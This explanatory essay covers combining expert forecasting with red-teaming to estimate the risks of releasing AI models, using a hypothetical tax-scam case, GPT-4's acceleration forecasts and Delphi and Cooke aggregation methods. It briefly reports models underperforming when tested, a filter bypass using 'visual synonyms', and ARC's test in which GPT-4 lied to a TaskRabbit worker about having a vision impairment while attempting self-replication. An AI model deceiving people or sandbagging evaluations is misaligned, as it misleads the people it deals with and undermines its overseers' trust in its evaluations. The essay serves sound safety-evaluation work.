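# Using expert forecasters to anticipate the risks of releasing an AI system

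## What a forecast adds to red-teaming

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests what people could make the model do. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. Companies also run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could be dangerous, such as troubleshoot work with viruses. The company uses the results in its release decision, which covers whether to launch, delay, restrict or withhold the model, and what terms of access and safeguards to set.

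A few developers and research groups have added forecasting to red-teaming. They ask people to estimate the probability that a model will cause harm after release, and how that probability would change if the developer delayed the release, restricted it or improved the safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a company's red team tests a chat model before release by asking for letters from a made-up tax office demanding a small overdue fee. In 41 of 50 tries, the model writes a letter that could fool somebody. The company has learned that the model can help with this kind of fraud, but it still doesn't know how much fraud to expect.

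### What the tests establish

The company knows that the model can write such letters under the conditions of the test, and anyone with access can confirm this by rerunning the prompts. Such a finding is often enough to act on, since a company doesn't need to estimate a probability before fixing a flaw that is easy to fix. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got sexual content past its defences, and that OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch.

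A red-team test that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds some, because it may have missed rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how likely this is. If a model refuses 520 harmful requests out of 520, which is the size of a well-known public test set, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it complies with fewer than about one in 174 such requests. That may be enough for common kinds of misbehaviour. But a model that complies once in a thousand times would still refuse all 520 requests 59 percent of the time, and the tester would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5 percent. If the true rate is one in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts leave a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets consist largely of variations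 on a few templates.

Skilled red-teamers get more out of each attempt because they adapt. If a campaign would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones (Kaur's illustrative numbers), its failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But someone has to estimate the starting odds, so even interpreting the test result requires a judgement about probabilities, before anyone considers what the test didn't cover. A person who starts at 50 percent ends at 10 percent, while a person who starts at 1 percent ends at about 0.1 percent.

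A red-teaming test covers only its own prompts. Kaur shows that finding no failures in a test puts no upper limit on failures in real use, unless one assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in the world. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested. Red-teaming results also depend on who is on the team, their instructions and which tools the model can use. The report concludes that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

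### From a test result to harm

Between the 41 letters and a pensioner's lost savings lie several further steps. It helps to split the path into four links.

| Link | In the tax-letter case | What testing supplies | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model write a convincing letter? | A direct measurement | How much this adds to what fraudsters can already do |
| Access | Can fraudsters get the model, and get past its safeguards? | Whether known tricks defeat the safeguards | The effect of price and account checks; tricks nobody has tried |
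| Attempt | How many fraudsters will try, and how often? | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Success and damage | Do victims pay, with banks and spam filters in the way? | A partial answer, from trials with volunteers | Real defences and real losses |

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, and say that a test score shows that a capability exists but not how likely or how harmful its use would be. The models of AI-aided cyberattack that they review treat the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage as separate quantities. AI can raise one of these without changing the others.

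Even the capability link is less certain than it looks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely compare their results with what motivated people could do using ordinary tools such as web search. Scam letters existed long before chatbots, and if a fraudster can copy one in a minute, a result of 41 out of 50 overstates what the model contributes.

A single red-team observation can leave the later steps towards harm unclear. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for that model, describes a red-teamer who connected GPT-4 to a literature search and a chemical catalogue and, starting from a leukaemia drug, found alternative compounds for sale. The tester then tried to buy one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier required a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier knew of the tester's university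 post or had just mishandled the package. One purchase can't show how often such checks would stop someone the supplier didn't know.

Controlled experiments go further than red-teaming because they compare people who have a model with people who don't, but forecasters are still needed to estimate how a gain in skill would change the risk of an outbreak. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave novices a set of laboratory tasks, letting some use language models and others only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters and specialists what such results would mean for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. When respondents imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of the novices with language models succeeded, against 5 percent of the others, their median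 estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The estimate only roughly doubled, despite the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because respondents thought a novice would need much besides laboratory skill to cause an epidemic.

### Turning a finding into a question

A forecast, as the word is used here, is a probability for an event that will or will not happen by a stated date. Most of the work lies in writing the question. The tax-letter finding could lead to any of these:

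- Vague: will the new model make tax scams worse?
- Resolvable: will the FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2027 put losses in complaints that mention AI above $1.8 billion?
- Conditional: if the company launches with a filter that blocks letters in the name of a public authority, how likely is it that within twelve months a US court filing or FBI notice names the model as a tool in impersonation scams that cost victims at least $1 million? And how likely is it if the company launches without the filter?

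No answer to the vague question can be shown to be wrong. Two panellists who both answer 70 percent may have different victims, years and amounts in mind, and after a bad year each can claim to have seen it coming. The FBI question specifies a source, a number and a year, so two people who disagree will find out who was closer. It still needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as yes or no and who will judge. The rules here might be that the first published edition counts, that the question lapses if the FBI drops the figure, and that a named person settles disputes.

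The FBI question also gives a panellist a baseline. The bureau counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports more than 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses. That is about 4 percent of the $21 billion that Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports for all cyber-enabled crime against Americans that year. To reach a threshold of $1.8 billion, AI-related losses would have to double in two years. With only one year of data, the panellist has no trend to extend and has to think about how fast such fraud might grow.

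However, the choice of source also affects the answer. The FBI said that its AI figures may be too low. A victim who thinks a clerk wrote the letter won't mention AI in the complaint. A "yes" in 2028 could therefore mean that fraud increased, or only that more victims suspected AI. The question writer could instead use total losses from government impersonation, which IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, puts at $797.9 million for 2025. That total doesn't depend on victims spotting AI, but it includes scams that didn't involve it.

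Neither figure isolates one company's model. A filter on one product would barely move a national total, so the filter question uses a narrower outcome that is more closely tied to the model. The panel answers it with two conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a particular condition, in this case a launch with the filter or a launch without it. Suppose the panel answers 4 percent with the filter and 10 percent without (these numbers are invented too). The company can weigh that six-point gap against the cost of the filter and the honest customers it would annoy.

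The company will launch either with the filter or without it, so only one of the panellists' two forecasts can be checked. And the gap between the forecasts measures the filter's effect only if the panellists hold everything else equal, which would make it a causal forecast. If they suspect that the company would add the filter only after seeing signs of abuse, they will treat the filter as evidence of abuse and raise their forecast for a launch with it. A question writer can avoid this by telling them to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the company adds the filter.

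A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives a scam a 4 percent chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or merely unlucky. Over many questions, forecasters can be judged on their calibration, which is how closely their probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them happens. Scoring formulas turn this record into a number. The record builds up very slowly for rare disasters, since one with a 0.3 percent chance each year would take more than 300 years to happen, on average. Organisers therefore have to check calibration on nearer and more common events and hope that it carries over to rare ones.

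### Whom to ask

Panels on AI risk usually include both superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers pick for their record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, and adds that it means forecasting at the top human level, not being right every time. Domain experts are specialists in the field where harm would occur, such as virology or cybersecurity, and organisers pick them for their knowledge rather than their forecasting record.

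In the tax-letter case, a fraud investigator would know which payments banks hold back and what gangs already pay for a good letter. A superforecaster would probably begin with the $893 million and look up how quickly other new kinds of fraud grew. Consulting both seems sensible.

Research gives some reason to doubt both superforecasters and subject experts when either group is used alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises earlier findings that superforecasters are rare, that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own area, and that skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another. The last finding counts against the superforecasters on the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, who were invited for their results in geopolitical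 tournaments. Of the panel's experts, 78 percent had a doctorate, and most had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Still, when Parry and colleagues compared predictions of the Active Site trial with its results, the superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst. The groups were small, and the differences could be due to chance.

Experts also make forecasts more credible. In a forum post titled *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the institute's chief executive notes that ordinary forecasting platforms rarely attract the kinds of experts policymakers rely on. A minister may ignore a forecast from anonymous tournament winners, no matter how good their record is.

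### Where a forecast can enter a launch

A developer could ask for forecasts at several points, and the useful question changes each time.

- Before training ends, the developer can forecast what the model will be able to do, and so which tests and safeguards to prepare. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did this by extrapolation, for AI systems in general. It projected that by early 2026 AI agents would solve 55 percent of a standard set of software tasks with little effort to draw out their best performance, and 85 percent with more. This covers only the capability link.
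- After red-teaming, a panel can take the findings and estimate the rest of the chain. Forecasters need this material: Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without prior data. The timing matters too, because a red team may have tested an early version. Ahmad and colleagues warn that added capabilities or safeguards can make such findings obsolete.
- When the company sets the launch terms, it can ask for conditional forecasts about a delay, a restricted release or an extra safeguard. OpenAI consulted forecasters in this way before it launched GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that forecasts of this type, such as how much a safeguard would reduce risk, are often the most helpful to decision-makers.
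- After release, the questions start to resolve. The company can see whether the tax letters turned up in real scams, and whose forecasts deserve more weight next time.

Forecasts are most needed when testing is inconclusive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Those companies had to act on some view of how likely misuse was, whether or not they quantified it.

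Few developers have published forecasting exercises of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says in a post that its work has informed frontier AI companies' policies on what to do as their models grow more capable, but that confidentiality prevents the institute from sharing many details. This may well be true, but it comes from an interested party, as disclosed there, and outsiders can't check it.

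Much of the evidence comes from panels outside the AI laboratories. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters thought the risk of an epidemic would change if language models reached certain capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI-driven disasters, in which many of the questions were tied to particular scenarios of AI progress. These panels considered hypothetical capabilities and the state of the world in some future year, which is a different task from advising a company on whether to launch a particular model next month.

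## The forecasters consulted before the launch of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. One paragraph of the accompanying system card describes how the company had asked forecasters to predict the effects of launching the model in different ways.

OpenAI asked these forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 would affect competition between AI companies, not how often people would misuse the model. A red team can't find out that effect by testing a model. Testers could work with GPT-4 for months without learning whether Google would bring a launch forward because of it. Unlike the tax-letter scam, the harm also wouldn't require misuse, since the launch could push rivals to cut corners even if every customer behaved well.

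### What OpenAI asked, and what it reported

OpenAI called this danger "acceleration risk", meaning the risk that developers start racing each other and that the race lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. In a footnote, the company linked the concern to its charter, where it promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. The charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this trigger would require a forecast, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the quoted passage who would make it.

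OpenAI recruited "expert forecasters", whom it chose for their quantitative track records in competitive forecasting. This is similar to how organisers choose superforecasters, although OpenAI didn't use that term. The forecasters predicted how changes to the launch, such as to its timing, communication strategy or method of commercialisation, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk.

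The forecasters predicted that "several things" would reduce acceleration, but OpenAI listed only two: delaying the launch by a further six months, and using a quieter communication strategy than it had for GPT-3, its 2020 model. OpenAI reported no prediction about commercialisation, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters thought it mattered how OpenAI sold GPT-4.

OpenAI also evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability, apparently as separate work. It concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competitors' products. It also listed many conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how passed between scientists, and existing export control agreements.

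### OpenAI's response

OpenAI answered that recent deployments had shown that the effect of quiet communication "can be limited", particularly when a release gives people new abilities that are easy to access. It didn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. OpenAI had released it in November 2022 as a low-key "research preview", and users publicized it themselves.

OpenAI didn't respond to the prediction about a six-month delay in the acceleration section of the card. It wrote there that its approach to forecasting acceleration was "still experimental" and that it was working on more reliable estimates. This is a reason to put less weight on both predictions, but OpenAI didn't give it as the reason for going ahead.

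In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that concern about acceleration was one of the reasons it had spent months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. The number of months differs between versions of the card. An early copy, which forum readers quoted at the time, gives eight. The current version gives six and adds a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), began sooner. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4*, also gives six. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, about seven months before the launch, so the two figures may reflect different views of what counted as safety work.

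The GPT-4 system card doesn't give the date of the forecasting exercise, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts contributed to the wait that OpenAI had already accepted or came too late to affect it.

### A prediction about delay is not advice to delay

The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch of GPT-4 would reduce one risk. OpenAI didn't report in the system card that the forecasters recommended a delay, or that it had asked them to compare the benefits of a delay with the drawbacks. The card therefore doesn't show that OpenAI launched against their advice.

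OpenAI described the launch as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Waiting until September 2023 would have meant six months without those uses or that learning. A forecaster could therefore predict, without contradiction, that a delay would reduce acceleration and still favour an immediate launch.

The size of the effect also matters, and "would reduce acceleration" could describe a small effect or a large one. If the forecasters had expected a six-month delay to push back a rival's comparable model by one week, OpenAI could have accepted the forecast in full and still reasonably launched in March. If they had expected the delay to push back the rival's model by five months, the forecast would have been much harder to set aside.

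Some reduction is also close to automatic, because if rivals respond to GPT-4 once they see it, a later launch delays their response. It is harder to estimate how much they would have done in the meantime without seeing it, and the forecasters' numbers would have been useful for that.

Critics who noticed a gap between OpenAI's stated concern about racing and its conduct still had a fair point. The company commissioned forecasts about that risk and published one that said waiting would help. It gave no reason for not waiting, though it may have had a good one.

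### The launch that followed

OpenAI didn't delay the launch by a further six months. It is a little less clear whether it publicized the launch more quietly, since it published no measure of this.

In most respects, GPT-4's launch was more public than GPT-3's. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 with a research paper and later an interface for invited developers, but it released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on the first day. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) opens with a score in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the kind of result newspapers report. OpenAI's partners also had products ready. *GPT-4 Release*, a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one of them, Be My Eyes, an app that used GPT-4 to tell users what their phone camera was pointing at.

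OpenAI had published the size and design of GPT-3, but it withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training data, citing both competition and safety. This probably made GPT-4 harder to copy. But a race can also start when competitors and investors see what a model can do and decide to spend more, and withholding these details would have done little to prevent that.

Competitors released several AI systems in the following months. Anthropic introduced Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public the week after. Google announced a new underlying model, PaLM 2, in May. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, the same month. Google released Gemini in December.

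These dates can't show whether delaying GPT-4 would have slowed what looks like a race. Google and Baidu had announced their chatbots in February, before GPT-4 was out, and Anthropic can't have built Claude in response to a launch on the same day. ChatGPT had already alarmed the industry. The July models could more plausibly be reactions to GPT-4, but both companies might have released them in July anyway. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until mid-September, rivals might have felt less pressure, or one of them might have taken the lead over the summer and set the pace instead.

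Launch dates also cover only part of acceleration risk. They don't show how safety standards or norms changed, because a company can release a model early after careful testing or late after very little testing.

### What OpenAI left out

| Missing detail | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The number of forecasters, their names and their records | Check the claimed skill, or judge how far one person's view could have moved the result |
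| The wording of the questions | Know whether the forecasters had the same launch in mind, for instance what counted as "quieter" |
| The indicators | Tell whether the predictions were about safety standards, norms or the speed of development |
| The probabilities and their spread | Distinguish a large effect from a trivial one, or a united panel from a divided one |
| The date of the exercise and the material provided | Know whether the forecasters had seen ChatGPT's reception, or which launch date the "further six months" started from |
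| The outcomes | Score the forecasts, or decide how much to trust the same people next time |

The most damaging omission is probably the indicators and their probabilities. With those, anyone could now score the forecasts that assumed a launch in March 2023, when GPT-4 did launch. One question, for example, might have been whether a competitor would release a model that matched GPT-4 on a named test within twelve months. Publishing them would have been much better than omitting them, even though the forecasts that assumed a delay couldn't be checked and a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily estimate a causal effect.

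OpenAI showed in the technical report that it could publish forecasts properly when it wanted to. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For one group it printed the predicted curve beside the result, which fitted closely. It reported that the predictions for the other groups did almost as well, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 fell short. It also predicted the model's final loss, a measure of error in predicting text, with the formula

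L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI wrote that it hoped registering such predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the acceleration forecasts. A company can check a prediction about a programming test within months, on its own computers, and without embarrassing anyone else. Forecasts about competitors take longer to check and depend on facts that those competitors keep private. Publishing them at launch might even have sped up the race, if a rival had read that a panel expected it to catch up within the year. OpenAI could still have given the size of the panel, and published the rest a few years later.

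### The red-teaming in the same card

OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological risk, law and education. It chose them for their research or experience in the area of risk, whereas it had chosen the forecasters for their track record. It acknowledged that this favoured people with advanced degrees or industry careers and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection had probably affected what the testers looked for. In the technical report, OpenAI thanks 41 outside testers by name and adds that taking part doesn't mean endorsing its launch plans. The report doesn't credit the outside forecasters or extend the disclaimer to them, though it does credit four OpenAI employees with "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker.

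The red-teaming is much more useful to a reader. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring workers through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. When one worker asked whether the model was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

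ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own, but it had tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. The released version had a longer context window and was better at solving problems in some of the areas that had held the earlier versions back. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. OpenAI wrote that reliably judging the released model would require new experiments that fixed both problems. A reader can use these stated limits to question ARC's finding, but has nothing comparable for questioning the forecasts.

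The testers who examined weapons risks compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened some research by several hours without loss of accuracy. OpenAI noted that a weapon also takes materials and equipment that are often hard to get, and that the testers' work was "not intended to assess the probability" of someone using the model for this purpose. A forecasting panel could have estimated how much the saved hours would matter. The card describes using forecasters only on the question of racing, and gives no sign that OpenAI asked any to make this estimate.

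### Forecasts in later system cards and risk reports

System cards have grown much longer since 2023, but their conclusions about risk are still mostly verbal. OpenAI (2025) introduced the GPT-4.5 card by reporting that it had found no significant increase in safety risk over existing models in its evaluations, a comparison that doesn't commit the company to any probability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the company's sources of evidence: automated evaluations, trials of how much a model helps people, red-teaming by outside experts and assessments by third parties. The list doesn't include forecasters, though Anthropic may well use forecasts that it doesn't publish.

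Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates in words the company's overall contribution to four kinds of catastrophe, not only that of single models. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", the risks from sabotage by AI models and the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". One reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another could take it to mean one in a million, because the phrase doesn't specify a probability.

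Many measurements exist for the earlier steps that could lead to harm. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The ratio was 2.53, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic applied those protections anyway. It wrote that it is hard to estimate from such results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Anthropic also consulted outside specialists on these threats, including staff from Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It reported their influence on its views but no probabilities from them.

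The closest later equivalent to OpenAI's paragraph is a section of the same report called "Acceleration dynamics". In it, Anthropic accepts that its models may speed up other developers, who can train on the models' outputs, learn from leaks or attract more investment once AI has proved profitable. As far as the section shows, Anthropic consulted no forecasters about these effects, which it calls "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze".

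Anthropic also disputes an assumption behind the GPT-4 exercise, that acceleration makes things worse. Faster progress leaves less time to study moderately capable systems, improve safeguards and pass regulation. But it might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, or bring about advanced AI while computing hardware is still fairly scarce, which would limit how suddenly progress could speed up further. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument. If it is even partly right, a forecast that delay reduces acceleration doesn't establish that delay reduces harm, and a panel would need to be asked about harm separately.

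Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with better tools and within three months, have a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. All 16 answered no. They were insiders judging a capability, and their answers didn't show how likely they thought it was, because a person at 45 percent and a person at 2 percent would both say no. METR (2026), an evaluation group that began as the ARC team behind the GPT-4 test, reviewed the report and found that the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse question and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

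According to a footnote in the risk report, Anthropic sometimes makes rough internal estimates of expected damages to decide which threats to prioritize. It multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the results. At other times it reasons informally. The footnote doesn't include any of the estimates.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic (2026) explains on its website that incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. The new rating also applied to the models it released in the autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An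 outsider can't tell from the change in wording whether the incidents doubled Anthropic's estimate or multiplied it by fifty, or what would have to happen for "low" to turn out wrong.

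## How forecasts are recorded, combined and scored

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's forecast. To make a forecast checkable, the organiser has to write down the questions and probabilities before the outcome is known. The organiser also has to collect the answers in a way that stops panellists from copying one another.

### Running a panel

The organiser should begin by consulting whoever will make the release decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for forecasting in US national security, recommends involving decision-makers in writing the questions and using a formal process to turn policy concerns into specific, quantifiable questions. In the tax-letter case, the launch manager might say she would pay for the filter if it cut the chance of a million-dollar scam by at least three percentage points. The question writer can then replace the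 general question about AI fraud with one about the filter.

A colleague who had no part in the writing should then look for outcomes that the resolution criteria don't cover. Some problems will still get through. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Despite extensive vetting, the researchers had to exclude one question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

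Next, the organiser briefs the panel. Everyone gets the same material: the question, the rules, past figures and, for a release, the red team's findings. The choice of figures matters because people's forecasts can be pulled toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the limitations of expert surveys. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it gave a baseline of 2 percent, from an early version of an academic paper. A later version put the figure between 1.6 and 6.6 percent. The median expert forecast was 18 percent, and no one can say what it would have been with a baseline of 4 percent. But Murphy and colleagues disclosed the baseline, so readers can at least allow for it.

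Each panellist then privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it, before hearing anyone else's. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and their explanations averaged 92 words. The institute pays them $2,000 for a year. Some skip questions they have inside information about. A company running its own release panel would probably want those people to answer, but should note what they knew.

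After the private round, the panellists see each other's reasons and may revise their forecasts. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a common form of this process. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used it in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and also gave the panel data on comparable past innovations.

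Suppose a superforecaster on the tax-letter panel lowers a forecast from 10 percent to 4 after learning from the fraud investigator that banks hold most first-time payments for a day. That revision is good because it reflects new information. If another panellist makes the same change because she dislikes being the odd one out, the panel loses whatever she knew. Both end at 4 percent, so the organiser should keep the forecasts from both rounds and ask everyone who changed theirs to explain why.

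### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation worked on the problem of group pressure in the 1950s and 1960s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an experiment to get the most reliable consensus they could from a group of experts. They gave the experts a series of detailed questionnaires, with controlled feedback of opinions between rounds.

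*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes three features of the Delphi method. Group members don't learn who holds which opinion. They answer in several rounds, and before each new round they see the results of the last one, usually as a statistical summary. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median of the individual answers, so members don't have to negotiate a joint statement.

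*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. After seeing the group's results, any panellist whose answer lies outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) must defend or reconsider it. If five panellists answer 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 2 and 10 percent, the middle half runs from 0.3 to 2 percent, so those who answered 0.1 and 10 percent must defend or reconsider their answers.

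This rule brings out the reasons behind unusual answers, which a company would most want to hear before a launch. It also means that unusual answers require more writing, which a panellist can avoid by moving to 2 percent. Dalkey reports that in most cases a wide initial spread of opinions narrowed markedly from round to round, but people converge when they tire of arguing as well as when they learn something.

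*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also published by RAND, compared the Delphi method with the standards of the time for experiments, sampling and questionnaire design. Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should use more rigorous questionnaires instead, except perhaps when generating ideas informally.

Researchers have continued to use the Delphi method to forecast AI's future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review by Alon and colleagues that covers 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024. It also describes a newer variant that uses generative AI to support the process, which might make it shorter and reduce the number of experts who drop out. Speed would matter to a company with a launch date, because four rounds of questionnaires could take months, while two online rounds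 might fit into a week.

Delphi's private answers and exchange of reasons seem well worth keeping for a release panel. Seeking consensus is harder to justify, because a company can act sensibly on a divided forecast if it knows the panel is divided.

### Cooke's performance weights

Delphi panels have usually counted every member equally, though Helmer-Hirschberg already mentions giving some opinions more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to set the weights using a test. He described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, and it has since become a standard method in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology.

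Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert estimates a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the truth falls into the bins 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time in the long run.

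Cooke measures the distance between the observed shares s and these ideal shares p with

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For N seed questions, he compares 2N × I with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the calibration score, which is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of about 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and a score of about 0.00014.

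Experts could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Information scores usually differ by only a small factor between experts, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. In the example, the overconfident expert would have almost no influence on the result, regardless of reputation.

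Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from domain experts as one of the obstacles to modelling AI risk. Cooke's method at least measures how well calibrated the experts are, but it depends on good seed questions. A company could ask about the results of evaluations that it hasn't published yet, or about next quarter's fraud complaints. But someone who answers those well may not be good at estimating the chance of a billion-dollar fraud, and 20 questions is a short test.

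### Combining five estimates

Most panels on AI risk use simpler rules, and the choice of rule can determine whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose the company asks five panellists how likely it is that a single fraud scheme using the model will cost victims more than $1 billion within a year of release. Their final answers are the five above: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 2 and 10 percent. Suppose also that the company has set a risk threshold of 1 percent, above which it must delay the release.

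| Rule | Result | Outcome under the 1 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 percent | Delay |
| Median | 0.5 percent | Launch |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8 percent | Launch |

The mean is right if the company believes that one of the five panellists has the correct picture but doesn't know which one. Each forecast then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, so the overall probability is the average of the five. The mean gives a worried minority a lot of influence. Here, the panellist at 10 percent accounts for 2 of the 2.6 percentage points. That is reasonable if she may know something the others don't, but not if she misread the question.

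The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. LEAP normally reports medians, but it uses means when respondents divide 100 percent among several scenarios, so that the group's answers still add up to 100. However, Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that the average of several well-calibrated people's forecasts is generally not well calibrated.

The median is a good choice when some answers may be typing errors, misunderstandings or attempts to sway the result. A panellist whose forecast of 10 percent is already above the median could raise it to 90 percent without changing the median. But the median would also stay the same if she raised her forecast because she was the only panellist who had read the red-team report.

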